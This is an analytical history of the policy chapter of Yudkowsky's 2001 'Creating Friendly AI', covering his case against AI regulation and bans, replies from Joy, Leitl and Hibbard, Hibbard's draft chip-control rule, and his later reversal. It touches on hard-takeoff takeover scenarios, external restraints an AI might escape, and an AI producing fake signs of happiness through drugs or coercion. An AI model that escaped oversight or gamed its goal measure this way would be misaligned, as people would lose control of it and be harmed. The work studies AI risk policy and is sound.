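# Yudkowsky's 2001 case against AI regulation in "Creating Friendly AI"

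## The 2001 document and its case for building AI early

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a book-length design document about how to build an artificial intelligence that would want to treat people well. Yudkowsky was 21 and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit he had co-founded the year before. Most of the document is about the AI's internal design, but one short chapter near the end is about policy. In it, Yudkowsky opposed government regulation of AI and attempts to stop it, and recommended speeding up the safe kind. These positions depend on his claim that humanity does better if a carefully built AI arrives early, which he argued for in the first half of the chapter.

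### Joy's essay and the Singularity Institute

The idea of stopping AI had reached a wide public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines and materials atom by atom) and robotics differ from twentieth-century weapons in two ways. Their products can copy themselves, so one mistake can multiply, and they require knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities, so small groups could use them to cause mass destruction. Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to run a robot as intelligent as a person, and thought such robots might replace humanity.

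Joy considered emigration into space and technological shields as ways to escape the danger, and rejected both. He argued instead for relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. As precedents, he cited the unilateral American abandonment of biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 conventions on biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that enforcement would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, including inspections of commercial laboratories and computer networks, and that scientists would have to report on their colleagues.

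This was surprising from a leading technologist. The journalist John Markoff (2000) called Joy an "unlikely prophet" who was departing from his industry's optimism. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were coming regardless and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer.

The Singularity Institute was founded during this debate, and its founders wanted the opposite of relinquishment. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins set it up on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and its tax filings gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI dates Yudkowsky's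 realisation that such an AI would not share human values by default to between 2000 and 2003, the period in which *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. Yudkowsky already treated safety as the central problem in that document, but he still meant to build the AI himself. He also had a stake in its policy advice, since he ended the chapter by naming support for the institute as one of the most effective ways to help. The institute had started taking donations in April 2001.

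### Drafts and section numbers

In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), a mailing-list message of 18 April, Yudkowsky recalled setting out the previous September to write a small supplement to "Coding a Transhuman AI", his paper on AI design. The supplement, "Creating Friendly AI", grew to 740 kilobytes, twice the length of everything else in the paper, including 34 kilobytes on policy.

The policy chapter has been numbered in three ways. In the April draft the supplement was part 4 of the larger paper, so policy was section 4.4 and regulation was 4.4.2.1. Yudkowsky separated the two works on 18 May and released version 1.0 on 15 June. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard used the web edition when he attacked the regulation passage in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003), which cites the passage as 4.2.1, the draft number without its leading 4. The later PDF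 counts the preface and an introduction to goal systems as chapters, so policy is chapter 6 and regulation is 6.2.1. The sentences Hibbard quotes are the same in the PDF. This report uses the PDF's section numbers from here on.

### Friendly AI, seed AI and the hard takeoff

Yudkowsky calls an AI Friendly if it benefits people and does not harm them, at any level of ability from the point where it can make plans in the real world. Capitalised "Friendliness" means behaviour that a human would recognise as benevolent. His working model centred on individual wishes. Under it, an AI should cause no involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to do what people ask. But he thought listing good behaviours was a small part of the job. The part peculiar to Friendly AI was building a mind that wants to learn what Friendliness is and keeps wanting to as it rewrites its own code.

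The rewriting matters because Yudkowsky expected the first powerful AI to be a seed AI, a program that understands its own design and improves it. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He expected this loop to end in a hard takeoff, a climb from human level or below to superintelligence (ability enormously beyond that of humans) in days or hours. He planned for this partly out of caution, as a bridge designer plans for far heavier traffic than anyone forecasts, and partly because he thought it the most likely course of events. The first AI to go through a hard takeoff could have almost absolute physical power over the world, so its makers would have to avoid any error they could not undo.

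This made Yudkowsky impatient with most of the existing discussion of AI safety, which he thought reflected an "adversarial attitude", the habit of treating the AI as an enemy to restrain. People with this attitude propose unbreakable laws, like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and then safeguards to protect the safeguards. Yudkowsky objected that these measures matter only after the AI has begun to want the wrong thing: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He compared a Friendly AI to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but didn't because it would have hurt people. He argued that an AI with full access to its own goals would leave them Friendly for the same reason. If that is right, safety depends on how well the designers understand what they are making, and therefore on who builds it first and when.

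### Choosing among risks

Yudkowsky classed AI as an existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for events that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom had ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth by probability among eleven scenarios for sudden extinction.

Yudkowsky objected to how people choose when every option is frightening. Suppose one course has a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk of extinction and a 5% chance of avoiding all risk, while another has a definite 20% risk of extinction. Someone who finds all existential risks equally unacceptable may prefer the first because only it offers a chance of complete safety. But its overall risk of extinction is 85.5%, more than four times that of the second. In the comparisons that follow in section 6.1, he tried to find the option with the lowest overall risk.

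### AI before nanotechnology

"Creating Friendly AI" first compares AI with other technologies, above all nanotechnology. Yudkowsky believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but considered this logically irrelevant. If both are coming, he argued, the question is how much success with one would help with the other. Only AI can have a conscience. A superintelligent Friendly AI might remove the nanotechnology problem altogether. Even one of roughly human ability could work on defences against rogue nanomachines while refusing to design weapons, and could come to be listened to in politics as an unbiased voice. Safe nanotechnology would offer no comparable help with AI.

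Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose each technology, faced without help from the other, carries a 30% chance of catastrophe. A Friendly AI would cut the nanotechnology risk to 5%, but mastery of nanotechnology would cut the AI risk only to 25%. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 66.5% if AI comes first (0.70 × 0.95) and 52.5% if nanotechnology does (0.70 × 0.75), so the order matters even though the starting risks are equal.

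Figures in Yudkowsky's glossary give a further reason for developing AI before nanotechnology, though he did not spell it out in the chapter. He put the output of a one-kilogram nanocomputer at about 10,000 times the upper estimate for a human brain. If nanotechnology came first, computing power would therefore become vastly more abundant, and by his next argument, that would be the worst setting in which to attempt AI.

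The comparison works only if nanotechnology is close behind. That was a respectable opinion in 2000, when Joy thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years. No such breakthrough had happened by 2020. The argument gives a reason to hurry only if another catastrophe is on the way.

### Computing power and the falling line

The second comparison does not depend on nanotechnology. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, and that figure was doubling every couple of years. Futurists usually drew this as a rising curve, with AI appearing when it crossed the level of the human brain. Yudkowsky instead imagined a falling line for the intelligence researchers need to create AI. The line starts far above human ability and sinks slowly, because more computing power makes up for less insight.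 The best current AI projects are a row of peaks below it, and AI arrives when the line reaches the tallest peak.

More computing power does not make Friendliness easier in the same way. Once somebody can build an AI at all, making it Friendly is a matter of architecture, content and depth of understanding. Yudkowsky listed five quantities that decide the outcome:

- the intelligence needed to create AI, which falls as computing power grows
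- the intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, which computing power leaves unchanged
- the intelligence needed to apply such a theory
- the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary
- how far differences in researchers' intelligence affect progress, as against differences in funding and plain luck

*Creating Friendly AI* argues that while creating AI is harder than working out Friendliness, any team able to do the first should also be able to do the second. Once more computing power makes AI the easier task, some teams will be clever enough to build an AI but not to make it safe, and their number will grow every year. If brilliant researchers still move faster than ordinary ones at that stage, humanity is "safer, though not safe", in Yudkowsky's words. If money matters more than brilliance, safety depends on how widely the field has learned and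 accepted a theory of Friendliness that someone else invented. With still more computing power, any good programmer could build an AI, and with a thousand times the power of a brain in one machine, AI might even come about by accident. More computing power would also mean a faster takeoff, perhaps from a less intelligent starting point.

On this account, waiting makes things worse. The argument assumes a favourable starting position, in which AI is harder than Friendliness when the line first touches a peak. Yudkowsky introduced this assumption with the word "hopefully" and did not argue for it. If Friendliness is the harder problem from the outset, the first team to build AI is already in the gap, and building it early does not help.

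The other weak point is the word "constant". The difficulty of inventing a theory of Friendliness does not change with computing power, but it may still change over time. Twenty more years of thought might produce a theory that faster chips alone would not. The argument therefore counts against delaying AI while computing power grows, but not against delaying it if computing power also stopped growing. Yudkowsky dismissed that possibility on practical grounds in his discussion of relinquishment.

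### What Friendliness costs

Yudkowsky thought that skipping the work on Friendliness was unlikely to let a careless project beat leading teams that knew how to build a Friendly AI. He expected a project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so the time saved would be small compared with the differences in speed that come from funding and talent. A careful project might also want a "controlled ascent", a built-in feature that pauses the AI if its self-improvement suddenly accelerates. He advised keeping any such pause short compared with the project's lead over its competitors.

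The estimate was not based on data, since nobody had built either part, and Yudkowsky called it a prediction of his own theory. It also covers only the labour of implementing a known design and excludes the years it might take to find that design.

He made one exception, for the case where computing power is very abundant. A team can then skip intelligent design and breed an AI by directed evolution, generating many variants, testing them, keeping the best and repeating. Friendliness is somewhat harder to achieve this way, and because the machine does most of the other work, teaching the AI Friendliness takes more of the programmers' time than any other task. A project that skipped this work would then win. Humanity might come through with ten first-rank projects in the race, Yudkowsky wrote, "but not a hundred". He gave no calculation, but a simple one supports his claim. If each project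 independently has a 95% chance of taking Friendliness seriously, the probability that all of them do is about 60% for ten projects and about 0.6% for a hundred.

### As soon as it is feasible

In section 6.1.5, Yudkowsky concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI shortly after AI first becomes computationally feasible. Elsewhere in the document, he wrote that trying very hard to develop Friendly AI was safer than waiting, developing some other technology first, or not trying.

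The conclusion reconciles two conflicting arguments about computing power. Yudkowsky saw its growth as a hazard because it lets less able teams build AI. But he did not want that growth to slow relative to other technologies, because AI needs it in order to arrive before nanotechnology. His solution was to let chips improve and make sure that Friendly AI kept pace.

Yudkowsky also argued that public approval would speed up AI and might bring donations to non-profit projects, which he hoped would be the more careful ones. Disapproval would slow AI research but hardly affect chip development, which is the combination to avoid according to his second argument. He thought public misinformation had "a good chance of peaking at the worst possible time".

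## The 2001 arguments against regulation and against a ban

If humanity is safest when a careful team builds AI early, then a policy's merit depends largely on which teams it helps. In section 6.2, Yudkowsky judged three policies this way and put his verdicts in the headings, with a minus sign for regulation and for relinquishment (a ban), and a plus sign for "selective support", which means speeding up the technology one prefers. He opposed regulation because he thought the rules would be wrong, so his objection did not depend on projects disobeying them. He opposed a ban because he expected some projects to disobey it.

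### Why legislators would choose the wrong rules

Yudkowsky had heard many proposals for making some feature of AI design compulsory, and the feature was always supposed to be "unbreakable", "absolute" or something similar. The familiar model was Asimov's three laws, under which a robot may not harm a human, must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. He thought such rules appealed to people because of how human promises work. In his account, people who can imagine breaking a promise have already weakened their commitment to it, and everyone knows that humans bend exceptions in their own favour, so people trust an absolute commitment far more than one that is 99.9% firm.

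In Yudkowsky's theory, none of this applies to an AI. An unconditional rule stops the AI from taking account of circumstances but is "not one bit stronger", because the AI has no temptation for the rule to overcome. He thought legislators would miss this and would also mistake the safest parts of his design for loopholes. His AI would treat its programmers' statements as evidence about what is good, so that it could later find and correct their mistakes, and it could revise its own goals. Someone who pictures an AI as a prisoner would see both features as ways to escape, and a law based on that view would forbid the AI from correcting itself.

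Yudkowsky accepted that Congress might come to understand the theory, but he wanted to see that happen before relying on it. His argument's weakness is that it depends on the theory being right. If designers cannot reliably make an AI want the right things, crude external limits may be the best protection available, and a legislator who insists on them is not making a mistake.

### What a court could check

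Even if Congress adopted the right theory, Yudkowsky saw no good way to enforce it. He contrasted Friendliness with a nanotechnology guideline that self-copying devices should encrypt their blueprints, so that any copying error scrambles the blueprint. An inspector can check for that fairly easily and, with more trouble, could check whether an AI contains particular components of a Friendly design. But Friendliness also depends on whether the AI and its programmers really share an aim, and whether the programmers were honest with themselves when they told it what is right. He could not see how anyone would verify those things.

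Yudkowsky compared such a law to one requiring modular code, which is software divided into parts that a programmer can change without breaking the others. Programmers who understand the idea try to write modular code and can learn to do it better. A law can only force the rest to write code that "looks modular, but probably isn't". AI developers had already promoted systems with this kind of superficial resemblance, claiming they had the neural architecture of the human brain when they resembled an earthworm's at most.

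Yudkowsky thought that a good law would have to let a court establish objectively that a project had complied, and that compliance would have to guarantee a Friendly AI. He did not believe that anyone could write such a law.

The difficulty is real, but Yudkowsky's test for regulation is very strict. Building codes are worth having because they make collapses rarer, even though they don't prevent all of them. Similarly, a rule that cut the risk from AI by a third would fail his test and still be valuable. To answer this objection, he would have to argue that the enforceable rules are harmful, not merely incomplete, and he did say that the only rules a government could practically enforce were ones like Asimov's. The point about courts therefore supports his conclusion only if he was also right about the damage such rules would do.

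Yudkowsky did want pressure on careless projects, but only informal pressure from people free to judge how well a project was doing. He thought lists of design features, test problems and performance measures could help these people but should not replace their judgement. He also objected to giving any theory official standing, including his own. He expected to improve "Creating Friendly AI" with time and experience, and thought politics would slow that work by replacing open argument with influence. He also objected on ethical grounds that the argument "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working once a second person makes it.

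### The ablest researchers and the review board

Instead of regulation, Yudkowsky relied on what he saw as an existing tendency for the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to solve the problems of Friendliness. Hibbard attacked this claim in 2003.

Yudkowsky made an earlier version of this argument on a futurist mailing list in September 2000. Eugene Leitl, a regular contributor, had said that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat of Armageddon. In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked whether Leitl was so sure he knew better than people capable of building an AI. He argued that voting and laws make sense for social life, where the same situations keep coming up, but that the first AI would be a one-time engineering decision, and the best course was to trust the engineer who made it.

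He did not extend this trust to everyone in the field. In *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the economist Robin Hanson that he would not trust a randomly selected AI researcher to make an AI Friendly, and that humanity would be doomed if it had to trust a thousand teams. He guessed that about 80% of AI scientists had benevolent intentions, compared with 70% of people in the street. Taken literally, that leaves a one-in-five chance that the winning team lacks benevolent intentions, in addition to the risk that it is incompetent.

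In "Creating Friendly AI", Yudkowsky weakened his case against regulation by conceding that a review board could do some good without understanding Friendliness better than the best researchers, or even the average ones. It would only need to be more competent than one of the leading projects. He thought the question was how much chaos the board would cause by enforcing its ideas on all the other projects.

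Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten projects are equally likely to finish first. Nine carry a 5% risk of disaster and the tenth carries 50%, so the overall risk is 9.5%. A board of middling competence has methods that carry a 20% risk. Imposing them on every project would raise the overall risk to 20%, while imposing them only on the worst project would lower it to 6.5%. The concession therefore supports a board that stops the worst practice and leaves more competent teams alone. However, the board would have to recognise those teams, and Yudkowsky doubted that an outside body could.

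His case for leaving the leading project alone relied on its talent, so it would weaken once computing power was abundant enough for less able teams to build an AI. The leading project might then no longer be the one most likely to get Friendliness right.

### Why a ban would not hold

Opponents of cloning or genetically modified food can succeed by keeping the technology rare, because a few secretive clinics do not change society. Yudkowsky argued against relinquishing AI and nanotechnology because they are "catalytic", meaning that a ban fails if anyone develops them even once. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle took the same view of Joy's proposal in an interview quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*. He said that a ban that is 99.99% effective leaves the technology to the 0.01% who ignore it.

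Joy had written that "we" must give these technologies up, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. A humanity united enough to decide against AI could more easily end world hunger or make every nation a liberal democracy. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Chips would keep improving, which would put AI within reach of nations that had not complied, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement", and eventually AI might emerge by accident. He wanted advocates of halting the growth of computing power to rid the world of nuclear weapons first, as a test case, since these have few or no civilian uses.

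The nuclear comparison is less decisive than Yudkowsky made it sound. Abolition would require governments to surrender weapons they already hold, whereas no one had a superintelligence in 2001. Preventing new countries from acquiring the bomb is a closer parallel, and international controls have had considerable success at that. But that success is partial, and he thought partial control of a catalytic technology would amount to failure.

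Yudkowsky saw some value in delay, and wrote that a ban on development could make sense if a few extra years were worth letting a noncompliant state or faction develop AI first. He clearly thought they were not, because he expected a ban to drive AI research underground. If society outlawed the research, or merely considered it irresponsible, the most advanced project would be far more likely to belong to a fringe group or rogue state that cared less about Friendliness. A ban would also take every project out of public view, cripple the academic spread of Friendliness theory and slow progress in AI more than progress in chips.

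In his section on regulation, Yudkowsky made none of these arguments and objected instead that researchers would have to follow a review board's bad advice. A project that has to satisfy a review board can continue in the open, so the argument about research going underground applies to regulation only when the rules are so strict that they amount to a ban.

Yudkowsky expected harm even from a campaign that never changed the law, because it would spread the idea that AI is evil and make people less willing to listen to his theory. A campaign could in principle avoid this by attacking researchers instead of AIs, and careless projects a little more than careful ones, but he thought that hoping for such a campaign "verges on fantasy". In his view, relinquishment kept attracting support because frightened people want to do something and would rather not think about a risk they cannot remove.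 This may explain why some people favoured a ban, but it doesn't show whether a ban could work. It also led him to worry that campaigners who could not imagine failing would make no plans for failure.

Other contributors to the mailing list were less sure that restrictions were impossible. The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, expected AI to improve slowly and to enter commercial use long before it surpassed humans. He thought the public would therefore have years to debate it, and that society might well police AI research if people came to fear the dangers more than they valued the benefits. Finney's forecast counters the claim that no one would try to restrict AI, but it does not show that a ban could cover every country.

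### The arithmetic of a failed ban

In the chapter, Yudkowsky used his gamble to illustrate a general mistake in reasoning. The gamble carried a 90% risk of extinction if it failed and 85.5% overall, against a definite 20%. About six weeks before releasing version 1.0, he had tied a similar example directly to Joy in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, a message of 30 April (Yudkowsky, 2001). There he compared a definite 20% risk with a gamble that had a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk, or 59.4% overall. He called the preference for the gamble the "basic emotional driver" behind relinquishment. The worse outcome he had in mind was rogue factions building AI or nanotechnology in secret.

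The same figures give the chance of success a ban needs before it is worth attempting. If *a* is the risk of going ahead, *f* the risk after a failed ban and *p* the chance that the ban succeeds, the ban is safer when (1 − *p*) × *f* is less than *a*, which means *p* must be greater than 1 − *a*/*f*.

| Figures | Risk of going ahead | Risk after a failed ban | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
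| "Creating Friendly AI" | 20% | 90% | about 78% |
| Message of 30 April 2001 | 20% | 60% | about 67% |
| Invented, with a higher risk of going ahead | 50% | 60% | about 17% |
| Invented, with a harmless failure | 60% | 60% | any chance at all |

Yudkowsky's figures were illustrations, not estimates, and he chose them so that attempting a ban would be plainly foolish. The low odds of success are only part of the reason. A ban with a 50% chance of working would still be a bad bet in both examples, because failure makes things three times worse than going ahead in one and four and a half times worse in the other. If a failed ban left things no worse than going ahead, even a 1% chance of success would make it worth attempting.

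The model also allows only two outcomes, complete success and failure. It leaves out a ban that delays AI by 20 years, which is close to what Yudkowsky's opponent on the list was asking for.

### Leitl's objection

Leitl thought that any real chance of catastrophe was reason enough not to build an AI. In the message that prompted Yudkowsky's arithmetic, Leitl wrote that Joy was "right on the money" but dismissed the word "relinquishment," and asked whether it was too much to "just hold the horses until we're ready." Yudkowsky answered that it was, unless Leitl could explain why slowing down lowers risk in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it raises risk.

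Leitl had sketched part of an explanation the previous autumn in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (Leitl, 2000). He conceded that no authority could contain even most of the danger, but argued that one could reduce the number of projects able to start a catastrophe. He saw no need to regulate AI until it came near a threatening level. Hardware below a certain threshold was safe, he argued, because even perfect software on it could not exceed human ability, though the internet as a whole was already powerful enough to need protection.

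If 100 dangerous projects each carry an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. If enforcement shuts down 80 of them, it falls to about 18%. But Yudkowsky expected the remaining projects to be the careless ones. If each of those 20 carries a 5% chance, the total is about 64%, so enforcement has not reduced the risk. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much more dangerous the projects that escape a ban are than the ones it stops, which neither side had measured.

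Yudkowsky and Leitl also disagreed about morality. In *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) objected that a mistaken attack on a laboratory would be deliberate murder, and that a rule allowing such attacks would let anyone kill the developers of a technology they distrusted. Leitl (2000), replying under the same heading, limited the rule to credible threats of extinction, which excluded genetically modified crops, and accepted that errors would occur. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More, another critic of Joy, went further than Yudkowsky did here and condemned relinquishment itself as both unworkable and "ethically appalling".

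Yudkowsky's best question was where a pause would lead. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, asked what would count as a win once AI, nanotechnology and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) were all outlawed. Leitl did not want to outlaw uploading, though. Leitl (2000), in *Re: Pointless*, called it irresponsible to build an AI before uploads existed, and thought uploads less dangerous because they would start out slow. When another contributor asked in May 2001 what "ready" meant, Leitl (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, said it meant making humanity less vulnerable, by having people gradually become uploads and improve themselves until they were indistinguishable from AIs and so no longer at their mercy.

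This gave the pause a goal but made it harder to sustain. Leitl believed that uploading was more difficult than AI and would take longer. He also expected hardware to improve much faster than human-written software, leaving vast unused capacity that someone could use to create an AI by artificial evolution. The authorities would thus have to hold AI back for a long time while it became easier to make, which is the situation Yudkowsky most wanted to avoid.

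Yudkowsky did not rule out uploading human minds on principle, but he thought a well-made Friendly AI should be visibly more trustworthy than any human. He proposed checking this with "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI must make good moral decisions with false information, deliberate bugs and half its mind switched off. He would have accepted a less thoroughly tested AI if the extra risk was small compared with the danger of waiting, from military nanotechnology, biological warfare or someone else's unfriendly AI.

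### Selective support

Yudkowsky instead favoured picking the technology one likes and trying to accelerate it. For the Singularity Institute, this meant running its own Friendly AI project, persuading other projects to take Friendliness seriously and spreading the theory as widely as possible. He had already settled on much the same course during the quarrel over bombing laboratories, when he wrote in another message titled *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* that all he could do was publish what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first to build it (Yudkowsky, 2000).

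Yudkowsky thought the great advantage of selective support was that it needs no threshold of political power. A ban on a catalytic technology, on his account, achieves nothing until it covers practically everyone. A regulation has no force until a legislature passes it. But one donor can pay for some research, and one convinced programmer can make one project safer, so each additional supporter helps.

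Selective support has a weakness in that it does not stop anyone. If a careless project is well ahead, the only options Yudkowsky offered a small, careful one were to overtake it or persuade its leaders to change course. It can also be hard to support Friendly AI without supporting AI in general. A careful team that publishes a better way to build minds also helps its careless rivals, who may adopt the method without the safeguards.

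### The premises of the case against a ban

Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that the right policy is the one with the lowest total risk of extinction, which is a value judgement that evidence cannot settle. His case against a ban also rests on four other premises.

1. A worldwide stop is infeasible. This is an empirical claim about politics and enforcement, and the answer could change as governments' fears and their means of inspection change. Yudkowsky supported it with comparisons to hunger, democracy and nuclear weapons, not with a study of how a ban might work.

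2. No one can restrain the growth of computing power. This is also empirical. It depends on how many companies and countries can make advanced chips, and on whether governments can control them. The progression from rogue states to a lone hacker requires this premise, since a ban that also froze computing power would not keep getting harder to enforce.

3. Careful projects can solve Friendliness in time. This is partly a technical question about whether a workable design exists and partly a forecast about who will find it and when. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Pointless*, expected his team to have observed an AI's goals thoroughly before letting it go on to superintelligence, and wanted to see it keep its Friendliness through at least one unaided change of philosophy or design. If the premise is false, the 20% option does not exist. Should going ahead carry an 80% risk and a failed ban 90%,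 a ban would need only an 11% chance of success to be the safer choice.

4. Failed bans do net harm. This is an empirical claim about cause and effect, but a difficult one to test, because it compares a world that tried to stop AI with one that did not. It also requires weighing any years gained against the character of whoever builds AI at the end of them.

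## Criticism, second thoughts and reversal, 2003 to 2023

In 2001 Yudkowsky trusted the most capable researchers to make AI safe. In a critique dated 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard raised the possibility that researchers would not make the decisions.

### Who would choose the AI's values

Hibbard expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them to want an AI that served everyone. But he thought wealthy organisations would get those ideas by reading published work, hiring or paying the researchers, or, in a government's case, seizing the research. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers, not the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Their owners would decide what the AIs learned to value. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political or military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could overrule them, by winning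 government regulation and an agency to enforce it. He had in mind the laws that restrain companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting the environment.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world and that the problem was "people doing it by accident". He said a company that tried to build an AI to serve its profits would get one that did something its builders had not intended, and that the builders would die with everyone else. He described people fighting over an AI's values as fighting over "who gets to commit suicide", because he thought anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it fair ones.

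This was also why he saw no use in enforcement. He could imagine rules so simple that a researcher could follow them safely without understanding them, but he could not write them and suspected they might be impossible. Any guidelines he could write would protect only a researcher who understood enough to have written them from scratch.

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was picturing a different kind of AI, a tool whose strength depends on how much computing power its owner can buy, with everyone's version improving at about the same rate. In this picture, giving AI values is easy, officials can tell from the design whether it is safe, and the owners' interests conflict with the public's so badly that overruling them is worth the loss of expertise. Yudkowsky rejected every part of this, but he conceded that if powerful organisations owned programs with large social effects and no capacity for rapid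 self-improvement, regulating them might be "ordinary politics". He objected to regulating AI that could go through a hard takeoff.

Hibbard was right about ownership. By 2022 Yudkowsky's own usual example of a reckless builder was Facebook AI Research, a laboratory inside one of the world's richest companies. Yudkowsky's point about accidents doesn't remove the case for regulation, because an owner chasing profit or power has a reason to hurry, and hurry causes accidents. Yudkowsky also supplied an argument for one kind of rule when he agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, since enough computing power might let people "brute-force" an AI they did not understand. A limit on computing power would address that danger without requiring officials to judge an AI's morality.

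### Hibbard's draft regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Hibbard answered three days later, warning that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement and that professionals would need to refine his ideas.

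Hibbard's rule covered any machine that learns, meaning its responses change over time, and performs at least *N* mathematical operations per second. Such a machine would have to start with "human happiness" as the only thing that reinforced its behaviour. Hibbard guessed 10<sup>15</sup> for *N*, which he thought was low enough that no machine below it would be much more intelligent than a human. Most weather models would be exempt because they do not learn, and the owners of other harmless programs could apply for exemptions and accept inspection.

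He offered two ways to enforce this. Under the stricter one, only a government project could build learning machines above the threshold. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with contractors and competing designs, and its funding would draw talented designers away from illegal work. Under the looser one, the government would also license outside projects, place inspectors inside their design teams and make the designers prove that they complied. In both versions, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design.

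Chips are everywhere but few factories make them, so Hibbard proposed catching illegal projects through the manufacturers. They would build a control into every chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N* (10<sup>12</sup> or 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second). The control would detect when the chip was working in a large cluster on a single connected problem, and would shut it down unless it had an inspection certificate. A government could also ban open sales of these chips and supply them only to certified server centres. The police would recruit informers among AI designers. International treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the threshold and create inspection bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes.

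Hibbard's threshold, *N*, quickly became outdated. His example of the kind of facility where machine intelligence would first appear was a Japanese supercomputer that performed 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, a twenty-fifth of *N*. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. A single chip therefore reaches the limit Hibbard set for a whole machine and exceeds his limit for open sale at least a thousandfold. A legislature that had adopted his numbers would have had to keep revising them.

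Hibbard considered a worse case, in which someone achieved human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second. One unrestricted chip would then be enough, and controls on clusters would miss it. He also imagined Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hiring brilliant designers. He answered that no plan covers every contingency, and that enforcement only had to last until a safe superintelligence existed.

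The weakest part of the draft is the goal it prescribes. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to produce whatever the program scored highly. But the program measures only signs of happiness, which a powerful machine could produce with drugs, coercion or faked images. The law would also force this goal on every project, even if the team had noticed the flaw. Yudkowsky had predicted the same harm from a review board. But the hardware controls do not depend on the goal. Without the happiness clause, the strict version is a ban on large learning machines with an exemption for one government project, and it is specific enough to answer at least the enforcement half of Yudkowsky's challenge.

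### What Yudkowsky withdrew and what he kept

Yudkowsky soon stopped recommending "Creating Friendly AI". In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) called a new book chapter the standard introduction to the subject and asked people to redirect their links to it. On his homepage, he also told readers to assume that anything from 2001 or earlier "was written by a different person" with the same name. This disclaimer covers the policy chapter, which dates from 2001, but it does not identify any argument as mistaken, and several of the chapter's arguments reappear in his later work.

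In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) sorted strategies by how much cooperation they need. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money, a "majoritarian" strategy needs most people or most countries, and a unanimous strategy fails if anybody defects. He classed speeding up a good technology as local and slowing down a bad one as majoritarian. He considered majoritarian strategies difficult but sometimes workable for people with decades to build a movement. Halting a technology usually needed unanimity, which he still called impossible.

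Yudkowsky was more favourable to legislation than he had been in 2001. He wrote that if a majority of Friendly AIs could keep the others from doing catastrophic damage, laws might require researchers to publish their Friendliness strategies or penalise those whose AIs did harm. Such laws might prevent enough mistakes, even if not all of them. He no longer demanded, as he had in 2001, that compliance guarantee a Friendly AI. But this argument applied only if there was no hard takeoff, and he still thought a sharp jump in intelligence more likely. He therefore kept the local strategy of making the first AI Friendly.

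In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) described where his haste had come from. He had grown up seeing scientists and engineers on one side and, on the other, the kind of people who once opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines, with regulators posing as the wise middle. In 1997 or 1998, an argument about nanotechnology made him realise that humanity could die out. Without rethinking his earlier conclusions, he decided to run "full steam ahead" on AI so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. This was what he had already planned to do, "but now, with a different reason".

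Yudkowsky's admission that he adopted the argument to protect a plan weakens the 2001 comparison between AI and nanotechnology as evidence of his judgement, because he would have favoured building AI early even without the comparison. The argument could still be sound despite his motive for adopting it.

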